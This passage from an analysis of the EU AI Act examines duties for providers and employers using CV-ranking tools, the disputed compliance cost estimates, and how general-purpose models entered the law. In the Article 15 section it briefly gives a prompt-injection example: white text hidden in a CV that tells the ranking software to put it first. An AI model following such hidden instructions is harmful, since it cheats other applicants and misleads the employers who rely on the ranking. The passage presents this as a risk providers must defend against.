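Article 10 sets rules for data. A provider that trained its tool on old job applications must know where they came from, why they were originally collected, how they were labelled and what is missing. It must also state what it assumes the data measure. Treating "was hired" as "was a good candidate" is a large assumption, because past recruiters may have rejected good candidates. The provider must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and correct them. The data must also suit the setting where the tool will be used, since CVs from Dublin may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in Warsaw.

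The 2021 proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No provider could have met that literally. Nobody could find every typo, wrong date and exaggeration in several hundred thousand CVs, for example. The final Act requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the intended purpose. This answers the technical objection without weakening the rule much, since a provider that never looks for errors still breaks it. But the new standard is vague, because the Act doesn't say how much checking is enough.

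The provider records all this in its technical documentation, a file that must let an inspector judge whether the tool complies. The provider must prepare the file before the first sale and keep it up to date and available for 10 years. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this option to small mid-caps.

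The tool itself must also automatically log events while it runs. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including when each search began and ended and who checked the match. For a ranking tool, it requires only that the log help people spot risks and monitor how the tool is working. The provider therefore seems free to store every applicant's score or much less, although the scores would matter a great deal to an applicant who later alleged discrimination. The provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

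The tool must come with instructions that explain its purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that make it less reliable and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions are written for the employer, and the applicant has no right to see them.

Human oversight under Article 14 depends partly on interface design. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret a ranking, ignore or reverse it, and stop the tool. A screen that showed only the top five names, with no way to reach the other 195, would be hard to defend. The design must also help recruiters stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The provider can add a warning or show the candidates within a band in random order, but it can't ensure that a busy recruiter reads the CVs far down the list.

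Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against attempts to manipulate the system, such as an applicant hiding white text in a CV that instructs the software to rank it first. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also prevent feedback loops. For example, if a tool recommends graduates of one university and then learns from the recruiters' decisions to hire them, it will recommend more of them.

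The provider also needs a quality management system with written policies on design, testing, data, record-keeping, incidents and managers' responsibilities. The system's scale depends on the size of the company. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises meet parts of this duty in a simplified way, and the 2026 amendment extended that to all small and medium-sized firms that are not tied to other companies. A provider that suspects its tool breaks the rules must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it at once and tell the employers that use it.

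Much of this is organisation and paperwork. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sort them:

| Main subject of the requirement | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A risk specific to AI, such as biased training data | 27 | 31% |
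| A process the provider must set up or run | 40 | 46% |
| A document or piece of information | 20 | 23% |

All 18 requirements in the article on risk management fell into the process category, and 14 of the 16 on instructions concerned documents. These figures partly support companies' complaints about bureaucracy, but they overstate the burden because every requirement counts equally, whether it is to print the provider's contact details or to make the system accurate. The process category also includes most of the rules on logging, a function that engineers have to build into the product. The four raters agreed least often about which requirements address AI-specific risks, so lawyers might have sorted them differently.

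The study is more useful as a warning against treating the Act as a checklist. Schnitzer and colleagues found 40 sources of AI risk in the Act's articles, but not *distribution shift*, where the world changes and a model's training data no longer resemble it. A ranking tool trained before remote work became common might misjudge job applicants who have never worked in an office. The provider still has to deal with this, because Article 9 covers every foreseeable risk that the provider can reasonably reduce, even if the Act doesn't name it.

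### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Checking whether the tool disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin generally requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin. EU data-protection law severely restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing how the tool treats men and women is legally easier.

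The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, "with the appropriate safeguards", and dropping the word "strictly". The EU's data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, objected in January 2026 that strict necessity should remain the test, according to the National Law Review.

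Lawmakers gave something to each side. Their new Article 4a extends the permission to everyone the Commission had in mind but restores "strictly necessary" and keeps all the 2024 safeguards:

- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work;
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
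- nobody passes the data to other parties or lets them see it;
- whoever holds the data deletes them once the bias is corrected, or earlier if their retention period ends; and
- the records explain why the data were strictly necessary.

A provider could, for instance, send the tool pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for the names, and check whether it ranks the ones with foreign names lower. If that test were good enough, the provider would not be allowed to collect real applicants' ethnic origin. But invented CVs may miss a bias that works through real applicants' postcodes, schools or hobbies. The provider would then have a good argument for using real data.

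The rule against sharing data may cause more trouble. The employer can ask applicants about their ethnic origin, but only the provider can retrain the model. Read literally, the rule bars the employer from passing the answers to the provider. The employer could probably still tell the provider that the tool had shortlisted 20% of one group and 10% of another, as long as nobody could identify individuals from the figures.

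Article 4a allows employers, and the makers of systems outside the high-risk list, to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. It belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the ranking tool's provider has been able to use it since 27 July 2026. Lawmakers wanted providers to be able to test and correct their systems before the high-risk duties begin.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

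Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct, which can be misleading. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that told everybody they were healthy could score about as well.

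The same thing happens in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them would do the work well:

| Tool | People shortlisted | Good candidates found | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 30 of 50 | 96% |
| B | 100 | 45 of 50 | 94% |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 of 50 | 95% |

Tool B finds nearly all the good candidates but is less accurate than a tool that rejects everyone. An employer that wants to hold few interviews would prefer A, while a good candidate would prefer B. The provider has to choose which measures to use and how to weigh them, and each choice favours somebody.

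The provider also has to decide how to measure them. Nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so the provider may have to use recruiters' past decisions as the right answers. The tool then scores well if it repeats those decisions, including the unfair ones. Even with a sound measurement, the provider needs a threshold. The Act doesn't specify whether finding 30 of 50 good candidates is enough, or whether it matters that human recruiters might find only 25.

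Technical standards will probably not settle the hard choices about accuracy. The Commission has told the standards bodies that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, so providers don't have to use the simple percentage of correct results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned standard to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics but to leave the hard choices to providers. Lawmakers could hardly have set one figure for both systems that detect tumours and systems that screen CVs. Instead, they required the provider to document its metrics, justify them and give the expected accuracy for relevant groups of people. This makes a bad choice easier to spot if someone other than the provider reads the documentation.

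### Who checks the provider's work?

The provider of the ranking tool checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and no outside review is required before the tool goes on sale. If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and adds a CE mark, which can be digital. It then registers itself and the tool in the EU database and may start selling. If it later changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment, unless it planned and documented the changes in advance, such as those that result from the tool continuing to learn from new data.

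A *notified body* is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The Act requires one in only some cases:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III systems other than biometric ones, including those for hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
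| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same, except that a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other Section A products | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI requirements added |

An extra condition applies to the last row. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover all the AI requirements. Those standards are late, and until they arrive this option has little value.

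The EDPB and EDPS asked in 2021 for outside assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule, and rights groups have criticised self-assessment ever since. A practical difficulty is that the notified bodies that would do this work have long experience of lifts and medical devices, but little of discrimination in recruitment. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III later, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

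Market surveillance authorities can also check systems that providers have assessed themselves. They can demand the documentation and the data used to train and test a system, and can demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. But they normally do this after the system is on sale, and they need a reason to pick one tool out of thousands. People notice when a lift door closes on someone, but an applicant whom a tool unfairly ranks 140th has no way of knowing it. The critics therefore have a better case for outside checks on hiring tools than on many physical products, even though the Act requires such checks mainly for products.

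An outside assessor would only partly solve the problem, because it would have to apply the same vague terms and the provider would be paying it. It would probably notice that a provider had never tested its tool on older applicants, but it would be much less able to say that finding 30 good candidates out of 50 was too few.

The Act adds some checks when a tool comes from outside the EU, mainly that the paperwork exists. The provider must appoint a representative in the EU, who has to end the arrangement and inform the authorities if the provider appears to be breaking the law. An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the assessment and that the documentation and CE mark are in place.

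### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting information about how the tool performs, following a written monitoring plan. The 2024 Act required the Commission to impose a template for this plan. The 2026 amendment lets providers design their own and requires the Commission only to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. For physical products these are mostly deaths, injuries and damage, but the Act also counts breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the ranking tool illegally discriminates against disabled applicants, for example, that is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. The provider must report it as soon as it finds that the tool probably caused the breach, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days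 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for certain breaches that affect people in several countries.

The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. For hiring, the monitoring and the bias tests matter more than the reporting deadlines, because someone must first notice the discrimination.

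### What the employer must do

The employer's main duty under Article 26 is to follow the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight of the tool to someone with the training and authority to overrule it. A junior assistant who may not depart from the ranking would not be enough. The employer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. It must also monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that the tool endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

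It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it uses such a system on its own workers, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Public authorities must register their use of a system, and may not use one that its provider has not registered.

An employer takes on the provider's much longer list of duties if it sells the tool under its own name, changes it substantially or turns a low-risk system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then help. Lawmakers specified in the 2026 amendment that helping includes handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for tests, and they made refusal punishable by a fine. But the provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If a general chatbot's terms clearly rule out such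 uses, an employer that uses it to rank applicants anyway would therefore have no right to help with its new duties.

### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. Parliament had demanded this assessment, and in July 2023 the Spanish Presidency asked governments whether they could accept the demand with changes, according to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*. In the final deal, governments accepted a lighter version, which DataGuidance describes as a "light obligation".

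Article 27's fundamental rights impact assessment is required of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Parliament had wanted it to cover nearly all deployers of Annex III systems. If a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, only the council has to do the assessment, even if the supermarket hires ten times as many people. The supermarket may still have to assess the risks under data-protection law.

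The council must describe how, when and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how staff will oversee the tool. It must also say what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one done by the provider. Since the 2026 amendment, it may also refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data-protection assessment, which should avoid some duplicated work.

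Article 27 has limited effects as well as a limited scope. Parliament's text would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not produce a plan to reduce its risks, but the final article has no such rule. A council could write that a tool might disadvantage older applicants, explain how they can complain, and start using it. However, the council would have put the risk in writing and told the regulator, which would make it harder to claim later that nobody could have known.

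### The right to an explanation

An applicant rejected by the council or the supermarket can ask for an explanation under Article 86, and it must be "clear and meaningful". The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of Annex III systems, except those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

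Data-protection law already gives people a right to information about decisions made entirely by machine. Article 86 also applies when a recruiter makes the final decision based on the tool's ranking. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

It is unclear when the right under Article 86 starts. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk classification and the main duties but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, an employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

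Suppose the tool ranked an applicant 140th out of 200 and the recruiter read only the top 20 CVs. The employer should have to tell her this, because it is the role the AI played. But the employer may not know why she came 140th, because it relies on the provider's instructions, which must describe the tool's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". If the tool can't give reasons for a ranking, the employer may be able to tell her little more than which information the tool considered and that it ranked her too low for anyone to read her CV.

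## What would compliance cost, and who would bear it?

For a firm of 20 people with one high-risk product, the published estimates imply a first-year cost of about €9,000 to about €300,000, depending mostly on whether the firm already has a quality management system. For the EU as a whole, forecasts have ranged from a few hundred million euros a year to more than €10 billion, mainly because forecasters disagreed about how many AI systems the high-risk duties would cover. Those duties don't begin until December 2027, so nobody can yet check the forecasts against actual costs.

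### The Commission's figures

Nearly everyone in this dispute used cost estimates from the same 2021 report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, who worked for the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, wrote it for the Commission. They took an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, and priced the staff time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

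| Requirement | Cost per system | Did the Commission count it as a cost to a careful provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because users would pay for it |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No, because careful firms ensure this anyway |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

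The total compliance cost is 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected it to fall to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025, because firms would do some of the work even without a law. This deduction is largely guesswork. They ranked industries by how much data they use, then assumed that the best-prepared industry would save half the cost and that the others would catch up at different speeds.

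The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) cut the figure further. It left out the last two requirements, which brought the cost down to about €10,000, and then deducted about a third for work that firms would do anyway. That left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body had to review the documents. The EU-wide estimate started from a forecast of €65 billion in AI investment in 2025. Compliance would cost about €3 billion if the duties covered every system, but the Commission assumed they would cover 5 to 15% of them, so it estimated €100 million to €500 million.

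Leaving out the cost of accuracy testing is only partly justified. A company can't sell a CV-ranking tool that doesn't work, so it would test the tool anyway. But its customers might never notice that the tool is less accurate for disabled applicants, so the company might not test for that unless the law required it.

The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each user €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but left this out of the total. If 100 employers used the same ranking tool, they could together spend €500,000 to €800,000 a year on oversight, far more than the provider's cost of €6,000 or €7,000. But an employer whose recruiters already read every CV might spend almost nothing extra.

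### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a pro-industry US think tank.

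The CEPS researchers replied that September. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems and many firms already do part of the work. The study's own tables support this explanation. Its higher forecast for the EU, with every system covered and nothing deducted for existing practice, adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. The same tables show how much each assumption matters:

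| Share of AI systems covered | Deduct what firms would do anyway? | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the share of systems covered. The total also depends on the market forecast. With the study's lower forecast, it would be €13.6 billion even if the duties covered every system.

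Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange with a Commission official, reported by Tech Monitor. He said sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules, and that the study's 10% figure was arbitrary. He was right that nobody had measured the actual share. But the Act lists particular uses of AI, not whole sectors, and even a 35% share would give about €11 billion, not €31 billion.

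The predicted fall in investment has weaker support. Tech Monitor puts it at €10.9 billion, the same as the yearly compliance cost, so Mueller seems to have assumed that every euro spent on compliance is a euro not invested in AI. But a firm might raise its prices or accept a lower profit instead, and better training data is itself an investment in the product. A firm might also drop the product, and then the whole €170,000 would be lost. A 17% rise in costs could therefore reduce investment by much less than 17%, or by more.

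### Does the firm already have a quality system?

Mueller's argument was stronger on quality management systems. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company of 100 people would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to build one from scratch and take its first product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company upgrading an existing system would initially pay €117,750 to €174,800.

Mueller wrote that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits if its turnover was €10 million. CEPS objected that he had probably added the highest set-up cost to the yearly cost, but the study also adds these costs, for a first-year total of €401,450. Mueller's mistake was to apply this figure, which is for a company of 100 people, to businesses with up to 50. For a company of 50, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000.

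These estimates came mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a medical software expert at Philips. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at a workshop considered them the most realistic. The estimates include the cost of outside audits, which are normal for medical devices but which the Act doesn't require for most Annex III systems.

Commission staff had left the quality management system out because they thought most companies making AI already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That is plausible for makers of medical devices but much less so for a new company that sells software to HR departments. Mueller was right to count it, since the Act requires a quality management system from every provider of a high-risk system. He also pointed out that if established firms already have such systems, the requirement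 mostly burdens new ones.

### One firm, two answers

Suppose a firm of 20 people has spent €170,000 developing a tool that ranks job applicants. In the low case, it follows good practice and only has to update its existing quality system. In the high case, it starts from nothing, meets every requirement at full cost and pays for outside audits. The low case uses the Commission's lowest figure for the product. The other figures come from Renda and colleagues, who treated part of the cost as fixed and assumed the rest rises with the number of staff.

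| First-year cost | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the requirements for the product | €6,000 | €29,300 |
| Building or updating the quality system, with training | €3,400 | €98,300 |
| Preparing the product's documents for assessment | – | €18,000 |
| Information-security system | – | €18,000 |
| One full-time employee to maintain the quality system | – | €62,400 |
| Outside audits and reviews | – | €72,100 |
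| Total | €9,400 | €298,100 |

The low total is under 6% of the development cost, and the high total is 175% of it. The high total overstates what this firm would pay, because a provider of hiring software is allowed to assess its own product. Without the outside audits, the total falls to about €226,000. A firm of 20 people may also not need a full-time employee for compliance. If a quarter of one person's time is enough, the total falls to about €179,000.

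Other assumptions make the high total too low. Most experts at the workshop that reviewed these figures thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and the estimates leave out fees for outside lawyers, whom small firms are more likely to need. A start-up without a quality system can therefore expect to pay at least tens of thousands of euros, and quite possibly more than €100,000, compared with the Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000.

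In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson also looked at costs for individual companies and left costs to the wider economy for later. That approach is more useful for now, because any total for Europe depends on what share of AI systems are high-risk, which nobody has measured.

### Why fixed costs favour large firms

In the high case, the firm would pay about €13,400 per employee, not counting the cost of meeting the requirements for the product. The same method gives about €4,000 per employee for a company of 100 people. A large company can also spread the cost of testing a product over more customers, and it is more likely to employ lawyers.

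The Commission accepted that small firms would be hit harder, but it gave two reasons not to exempt them. A small software company can affect millions of people, and large companies benefit less from their size than one might expect, because each new system needs its own data checks and documents. The Commission concluded that the rules would not create "a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), but it also conceded that the costs might discourage some of them from entering certain high-risk markets. The concession is more plausible than the conclusion, especially since the Commission was assuming costs of only a few thousand euros.

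The Commission also argued that it makes no economic difference whether the law puts the cost on developers or users, because developers will pass it on in their prices. This is likely if all competing products have the same duties. An American company that sells a CV-ranking tool in the EU must comply too, so all the developers can raise prices. But if customers respond by going back to sorting CVs by hand, the developer has to absorb some of the cost or lose sales.

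### What founders and investors expected

*AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) asked 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six European countries in October and November 2022 how the Act would affect them. appliedAI, the German initiative that also classified 106 business systems, ran the survey with help from national AI associations. The questions covered the risk class of each company's main product, the difficulty and cost of complying, and how the company planned to respond.

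At least a third of respondents thought their product would be high-risk. About half expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. Around 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, although the survey's summary gives the figure as 16%. Respondents rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements, and record-keeping and technical documentation as more manageable. Only 63 answered the cost question. Half of them expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly 20% expected to pay more.

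Liebl and Klein also surveyed 15 venture capital firms, and 73% of them expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. Klein told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* that a couple of investors planned to put more money into European AI start-ups, but most said they would choose other kinds of start-up in Europe or AI companies elsewhere. One investor said they had already moved a high-risk start-up to the United States because of the risk of such rules.

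The cost answers are all estimates, because no company had yet complied with the Act and its text wasn't final. Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they reached only part of the industry and didn't check how well respondents knew the law. Forty percent of the investors hadn't looked at the Act before the survey. The organisations behind the survey were also campaigning for changes, and in the foreword they called themselves "alarmed" by the answers. The survey is still good evidence of what people in the industry feared. If those fears lead investors to avoid high-risk start-ups, the companies will lose funding even if complying turns out to be cheap.

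The survey also includes an interview with a healthcare start-up that was developing a system to warn hospitals of dangerous pressure in patients' brains. The company expected certification under the existing medical-device rules to cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about a year. It couldn't estimate what the AI Act would add, and was considering switching to AI for music and other creative work. Most of the cost it could estimate came from the medical-device rules, but the AI Act's addition might still have been enough to make it switch. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, cites a report's more general point that accumulating rules raise compliance costs and make it harder for firms to enter a market.

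Data-protection law reduced the profits of exposed European businesses by 8.1% on average, and those of smaller ones by 8.5%, according to a paper by three Oxford economists cited by the Center for Data Innovation. This suggests that digital rules can be expensive, but it is a poor forecast of the AI Act's costs because data-protection law applies more broadly, to almost any company that handles personal data.

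### Relief for smaller firms

EU lawmakers kept the high-risk duties for small firms but made some of them easier to meet. Small firms face lower maximum fines, can use simpler technical documents and get priority access to supervised test programmes. Notified bodies must also consider small firms' needs when setting fees. The 2026 amendment extended much of this to small mid-caps (firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million). The amendment also requires notified bodies to accept the simplified documents, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from a lobby group for small technology firms.

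Lower fines save nothing for a firm that complies. On the 2021 figures, documents and records cost €4,390 per system, so simplifying them enough to halve that cost would save the firm with the ranking tool only about €2,200. A simpler quality system could save it far more, because building one is the largest cost in the high case.

In the supervised test programmes, called *regulatory sandboxes*, a company develops and tests a system with guidance from the authorities before putting it on sale. The firm with the ranking tool could agree a test plan with the regulator, learn which bias checks the regulator expects, and use the results as evidence in its own conformity assessment. If it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the tests, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary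 by the law firm Abreu Advogados, says small firms and small mid-caps now get priority in both national and EU-level sandboxes.

As evidence that sandboxes help, the Commission cited a study of one for financial companies. Firms that joined raised 15% more capital on average over the next two years, though some of the difference may be because regulators admitted firms that were already promising. In the 2022 survey, one start-up pointed out that it needed paying customers, who aren't found in sandboxes, and another worried about revealing how it had solved technical problems. A firm can learn in a sandbox what the law requires, but the Commission estimated that learning the rules is only a small part of the cost, and the firm still has to do the testing and write the documents.

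### The savings promised in 2025

When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025, it expected the simpler rules for small firms and small mid-caps, including simpler technical documents, to save companies at least €225 million a year, Eunews reported. The German AI Association, an industry group, cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure is for the Commission's whole package of changes to digital laws, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity.

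The €225 million saving is hard to reconcile with the 2021 estimates. At €4,390 per system, saving companies that much would require abolishing the documentation costs of about 51,000 systems a year. But the study's higher market forecast and 10% share imply only about 39,000 high-risk systems in the whole EU in 2025, including those made by large companies. The new estimate may include other savings or count more systems. If it doesn't, the Commission either underestimated the original costs or is now promising too much.

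### Could clear rules save buyers money?

The Commission's main reply to complaints about cost is that the Act should also increase demand, because customers will buy more AI if they trust it, and companies will invest with more confidence if they know what the law requires. It expected small firms to gain most, because large ones are already well known and can afford to deal with different rules in each country.

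Suppose 100 employers are interested in the ranking tool, and each would spend €1,000 checking whether it discriminates. If they could rely on the provider's tests instead, they would save €100,000 in total. That is more than ten times the provider's bill in the low case, but a third of it in the high case. The saving depends on employers trusting tests that the provider has run on its own product.

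Mueller told Tech Monitor there was no evidence that a lack of trust explained the weakness of European AI start-ups. The healthcare start-up gave some evidence that trust does matter, since the hospitals' lawyers preferred doing nothing to risking a mistake. But the start-up expected the AI Act to make the lawyers more cautious, because they didn't know what it would require. One contributor to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, a 2026 collection of views, argues that compliance can help a start-up win contracts, but only if it prepares its evidence early. The Commission estimated the costs but not the extra demand, so its figures can't show whether the demand would outweigh the costs.

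## How did general-purpose models such as ChatGPT change the law?

Products such as ChatGPT led EU lawmakers to add a chapter to the AI Act for companies that develop general-purpose models. These companies must document their models and respect EU copyright law, with some exemptions for those that release their models openly. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or models that escape human control. These duties apply regardless of a model's intended purpose, unlike the duties for high-risk systems.

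### A model without an intended purpose

The provider of a CV-ranking tool has to specify what the tool is for, and that purpose determines the provider's duties. A large language model can rank CVs, translate contracts and write poems, and its developer may have had none of these uses in mind. If the law classified the model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, the developer would have to manage the risks of hiring, credit scoring, policing and everything else in Annex III, even if no customer used the model for those purposes. But if the law applied only after a firm built a hiring tool on the model, that firm would have to account for training data it had never seen.

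The 2021 proposal did not deal with this problem. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* calls the proposal "conspicuously devoid" of references to general-purpose AI, a term few people outside the field knew at the time.

National governments were drafting rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Council's position of that December kept the rules from a Czech draft of late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The Council wanted to extend high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ones, but it left the Commission to work out the details later in secondary rules. A developer who read the text in 2022 therefore couldn't tell how much work it would create.

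Parliament's position of June 2023 applied earlier in the supply chain, to *foundation models*, the large models that companies build their products on. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a foundation model, the language model that writes its answers. Parliament put the requirements in the law itself and applied them before anyone had built the model into a product. The Council of the EU later observed that the two plans regulated different parts of the supply chain but seemed to have the same aims.

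### What the companies objected to

OpenAI began lobbying before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself. According to eDiscovery Today (2023), Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. TIME magazine published OpenAI's paper in June 2023, in Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), which contrasted it with the company's public calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*.

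OpenAI had a fair point about the design of the law, since GPT-3 was not built for any particular use and the high-risk list consists of uses. Its conclusion also suited the company, because it would have left most of the work to OpenAI's customers.

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, signed a letter asking the EU to revise Parliament's text, Fortune (2023) reported. The three founders of Mistral, a new French company that develops language models, also signed. In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, the executives complained that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use. They predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" and warned that innovative companies might move abroad and investors might withdraw their money.

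The letter gives no figures for those costs, so it is evidence of the executives' fears but not of the rules' effects. Despite their warnings, the executives accepted that safety tests before release, a duty of care in developing models and labels on AI-generated content "must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU regulator to work out the details with industry. The final Act came fairly close to this, but it put more duties in the law itself than they had wanted.

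### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

The more serious threat to Parliament's plan came from three large member states. In November 2023, weeks before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks come from the uses. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have worked as follows:

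1. Each developer publishes a *model card*, a document that describes what the model can do and where it fails. It might give the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the results of bias studies and the outcome of attempts to make the model misbehave.
2. A governance body helps to write guidelines and may check the cards.
3. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the authority makes suspected violations public.
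4. Nobody is punished at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency rules and fail to correct the problem, the EU can create penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

Only the model card was mandatory. A developer could have published an honest card for a dangerous model and kept selling it, at least until the EU had observed, assessed and passed legislation. In late November, AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

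Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had put pressure on their governments before the paper appeared. The paper doesn't mention either company, but its aim of helping "European players" to emerge matches their interests. They probably influenced it, though it's unclear how much. Governments also had their own reasons to want a European competitor to OpenAI.

In the paper, the three governments opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for some models. That looks odd as a favour to Mistral, because such a system might have bound mainly large American developers. The governments wanted the same code for large and small companies, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. They may have worried that customers would trust a regulated American model more than an unregulated European one, or that a successful European company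 would soon reach the upper tier.

### Why put duties on model developers?

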